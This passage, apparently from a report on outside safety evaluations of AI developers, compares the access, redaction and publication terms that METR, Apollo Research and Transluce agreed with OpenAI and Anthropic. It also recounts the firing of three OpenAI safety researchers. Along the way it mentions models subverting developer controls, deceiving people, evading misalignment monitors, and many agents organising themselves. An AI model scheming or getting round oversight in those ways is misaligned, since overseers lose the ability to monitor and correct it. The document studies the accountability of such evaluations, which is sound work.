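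| Who sets the questions | METR, within a process the companies joined | METR, with interview topics agreed in advance | Four claims agreed with OpenAI | Agreed focus on OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Redaction | Companies could remove or anonymise their private information | Anthropic could remove confidential information | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for non-public information, and Transluce may publish no results on internal-only models |
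| Veto | None over the report, but companies could leave silently | None over METR's broadest conclusions about risk | None over conclusions, but there are limits on using what staff say | None, as Transluce has editorial control within the limits above |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether they were important to its conclusions | That they affected its findings, and what kinds of evidence it could not discuss | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

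Apollo Research's four claims are that training did not encourage subversion (a model working against its developer's controls), that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Six weeks earlier, Apollo had published four claims that it thought every safety case about scheming must make, so it probably had a large part in choosing the four listed here.

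Agreeing on the questions helps calibration. "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" is far more definite than "the risk is very low", and one clear counterexample would refute it. Cotra complained that companies were not making claims this exact. But a list of questions written in advance can't include a danger nobody has imagined. A list from the spring of 2026 would probably not have mentioned 1,200 agents organising themselves on a message board.

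METR's agreement with OpenAI gives the evaluator more freedom within set limits. OpenAI chose the training run, and METR will decide what to look for in it, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR will be able to sample saved versions of the model and the records of OpenAI's misalignment monitors. The two have also agreed in outline on another test of the monitors. Constantin reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that OpenAI had already published four areas and seven principles that it wanted outside assessors to work to, so it still has a strong influence on the agenda.

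### Vetoes, redactions and silent exits

Publication terms can let a developer veto a whole report or only redact parts of it. Anthropic could have blocked several of METR's earlier reviews. In its assessment of February and March, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved what private information METR could disclose, but none had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft one week before publication, then made small edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

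METR let any company leave its pilot silently before approving the use of its information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and left, or how bad a private report would have had to be for one of the four to leave. METR offered this option to get companies to join an untried process, and without it there might have been no report. METR concedes that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

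OpenAI and its evaluators announced their pilots publicly, and Transluce did so weeks before its work was due to start. Apollo has promised two reports, one on training and one on tests, internal use and detection. If either fails to appear, people will ask why. Announcing an evaluation takes almost no effort and reveals no secrets, and it addresses the problem of silence, which later work building on Milgrom's identified as the weak point of voluntary disclosure.

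Redaction is easier to defend than a veto, but it can still remove most of what a reader needs, as it did in METR's assessment of Anthropic. So the right to describe what is missing matters a great deal. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential to its pilot. Transluce will go further and publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

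The wording of these rights can affect what readers can infer from a report. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. It removed some interesting supporting details without saying so. Where there is no note, readers can infer only that METR thought nothing important was missing.

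Two of OpenAI's restrictions are harder to justify as protection for trade secrets. The first bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. OpenAI may have competitive reasons to conceal how capable such a model is, but those reasons don't obviously apply to whether it deceives people. If Anthropic had imposed this rule on METR, the public would have seen a weaker case that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

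Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the board will know more than the public. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The full findings could correct the beliefs of the people who oversee the company even if the public report gives little detail. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of the organisation under assessment, so it is a better safeguard against an overconfident research team than against an overconfident board.

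The other restriction is that Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's mistaken or casual remark published as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that exists only in people's memories. METR's most useful correction of Anthropic, about pressure on the chain of thought, began with questions that the company at first answered wrongly. Formal attestation may make such answers more careful, but a developer can still be sincerely wrong.

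In its principles for assessors, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible when the finding is a way round a safeguard, since publishing it at once would help attackers. The delay can be short, as it was with the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. But a tendency to deceive might take months of retraining to fix, and there may be no known way to fix it. If the evaluator had to wait for a fix, the developer could in effect veto publication. A fixed deadline, after which the evaluator may publish the finding without the dangerous details, would avoid this.

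### The dismissals at OpenAI

By October 1st, 2026, OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of the same investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to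 outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked OpenAI to remove it when she no longer needed it.

OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising concerns. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company says that all three employees broke its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. That implies their contact with the group was part of the complaint. Forlini reports, however, that OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident when it spoke to *Fortune*. METR declined to comment.

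Outsiders could not tell which account was right because OpenAI had not disclosed specific violations. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. This is evidence of how little those people trust OpenAI, but not of what the three employees did. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and may have legal reasons not to discuss their cases in public.

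Whoever is right, the dismissals affect other employees in the same way. Someone at OpenAI who has to talk to an evaluator now knows that a colleague with the same job lost it, but doesn't know which conversation was the problem. In a letter of October 8th, the three wrote that their dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak. They have a stake in the dispute, and no survey of OpenAI's staff has tested their claim. But cautious people would say less under these conditions, and would hold back even things they are allowed to say.

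The November agreements set clearer limits, which may protect some employees. People on OpenAI's approved list can talk to Apollo knowing the company has agreed to it. But if someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. An employee who thinks managers are hiding a problem would be the least willing to accept this. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that they have a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. It also says that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

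The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end or narrow its work with METR. OpenAI continued the work and signed a new agreement about six weeks later. The agreement is narrower than METR's proposal, but METR had asked for a great deal, and there is no evidence that the dismissals affected the terms.

Evaluators could choose some of their interviewees at random from a list of relevant staff. OpenAI would then have less influence over what the evaluators heard, and employees who took part would not have to justify it. OpenAI could still specify in writing which secrets are off limits.

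### Which conditions have evidence behind them

The most direct evidence is on computing power and comes from AISI's comparison of token limits, but it covers only tests of what a model can do. No comparable experiment has varied the number of days or staff. Apollo would probably learn more about Astra in four months than it did in three days, but nobody has measured how much more.

Access is the best-supported term for evaluating written safety claims. METR's questions about training, the survey questionnaire and Anthropic's private report each revealed something that readers of the public reports could not see. These few cases come from one cooperative company, so they show that access can correct a claim, but not how often it does. They also provide no evidence about AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are still only proposals.

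The evidence on selection and payment comes from a stronger experiment, the Gujarat trial, but in a field further from AI. The trial tested its reforms only as a package, and the evidence from credit ratings on the effect of payment alone is mixed. This evidence doesn't show that unpaid AI evaluators are more accurate than paid ones. METR's account of its own compromises suggests that evaluators' dependence on developers for access deserves at least as much attention as fees.

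Support for the publication terms is mostly theoretical, apart from laboratory experiments in which people were not suspicious enough when information was withheld. METR's redacted assessment shows that an evaluator can publish an unwelcome conclusion without publishing most of the evidence for it. No one has tested whether readers judge the conclusion better when the evaluator has a right to describe the redactions. There is least evidence for protecting staff who talk to evaluators, although an evaluation could lose more from one employee who is afraid to speak than from any of the other restrictions.

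METR may soon provide a useful comparison, because it will have close to an employee's access at Anthropic and will work within an agreed training run at OpenAI. The companies differ in many other ways, so a difference in what METR finds would prove little by itself. It would be more informative for METR to record, for each important finding at Anthropic, whether OpenAI's terms would also have allowed it.
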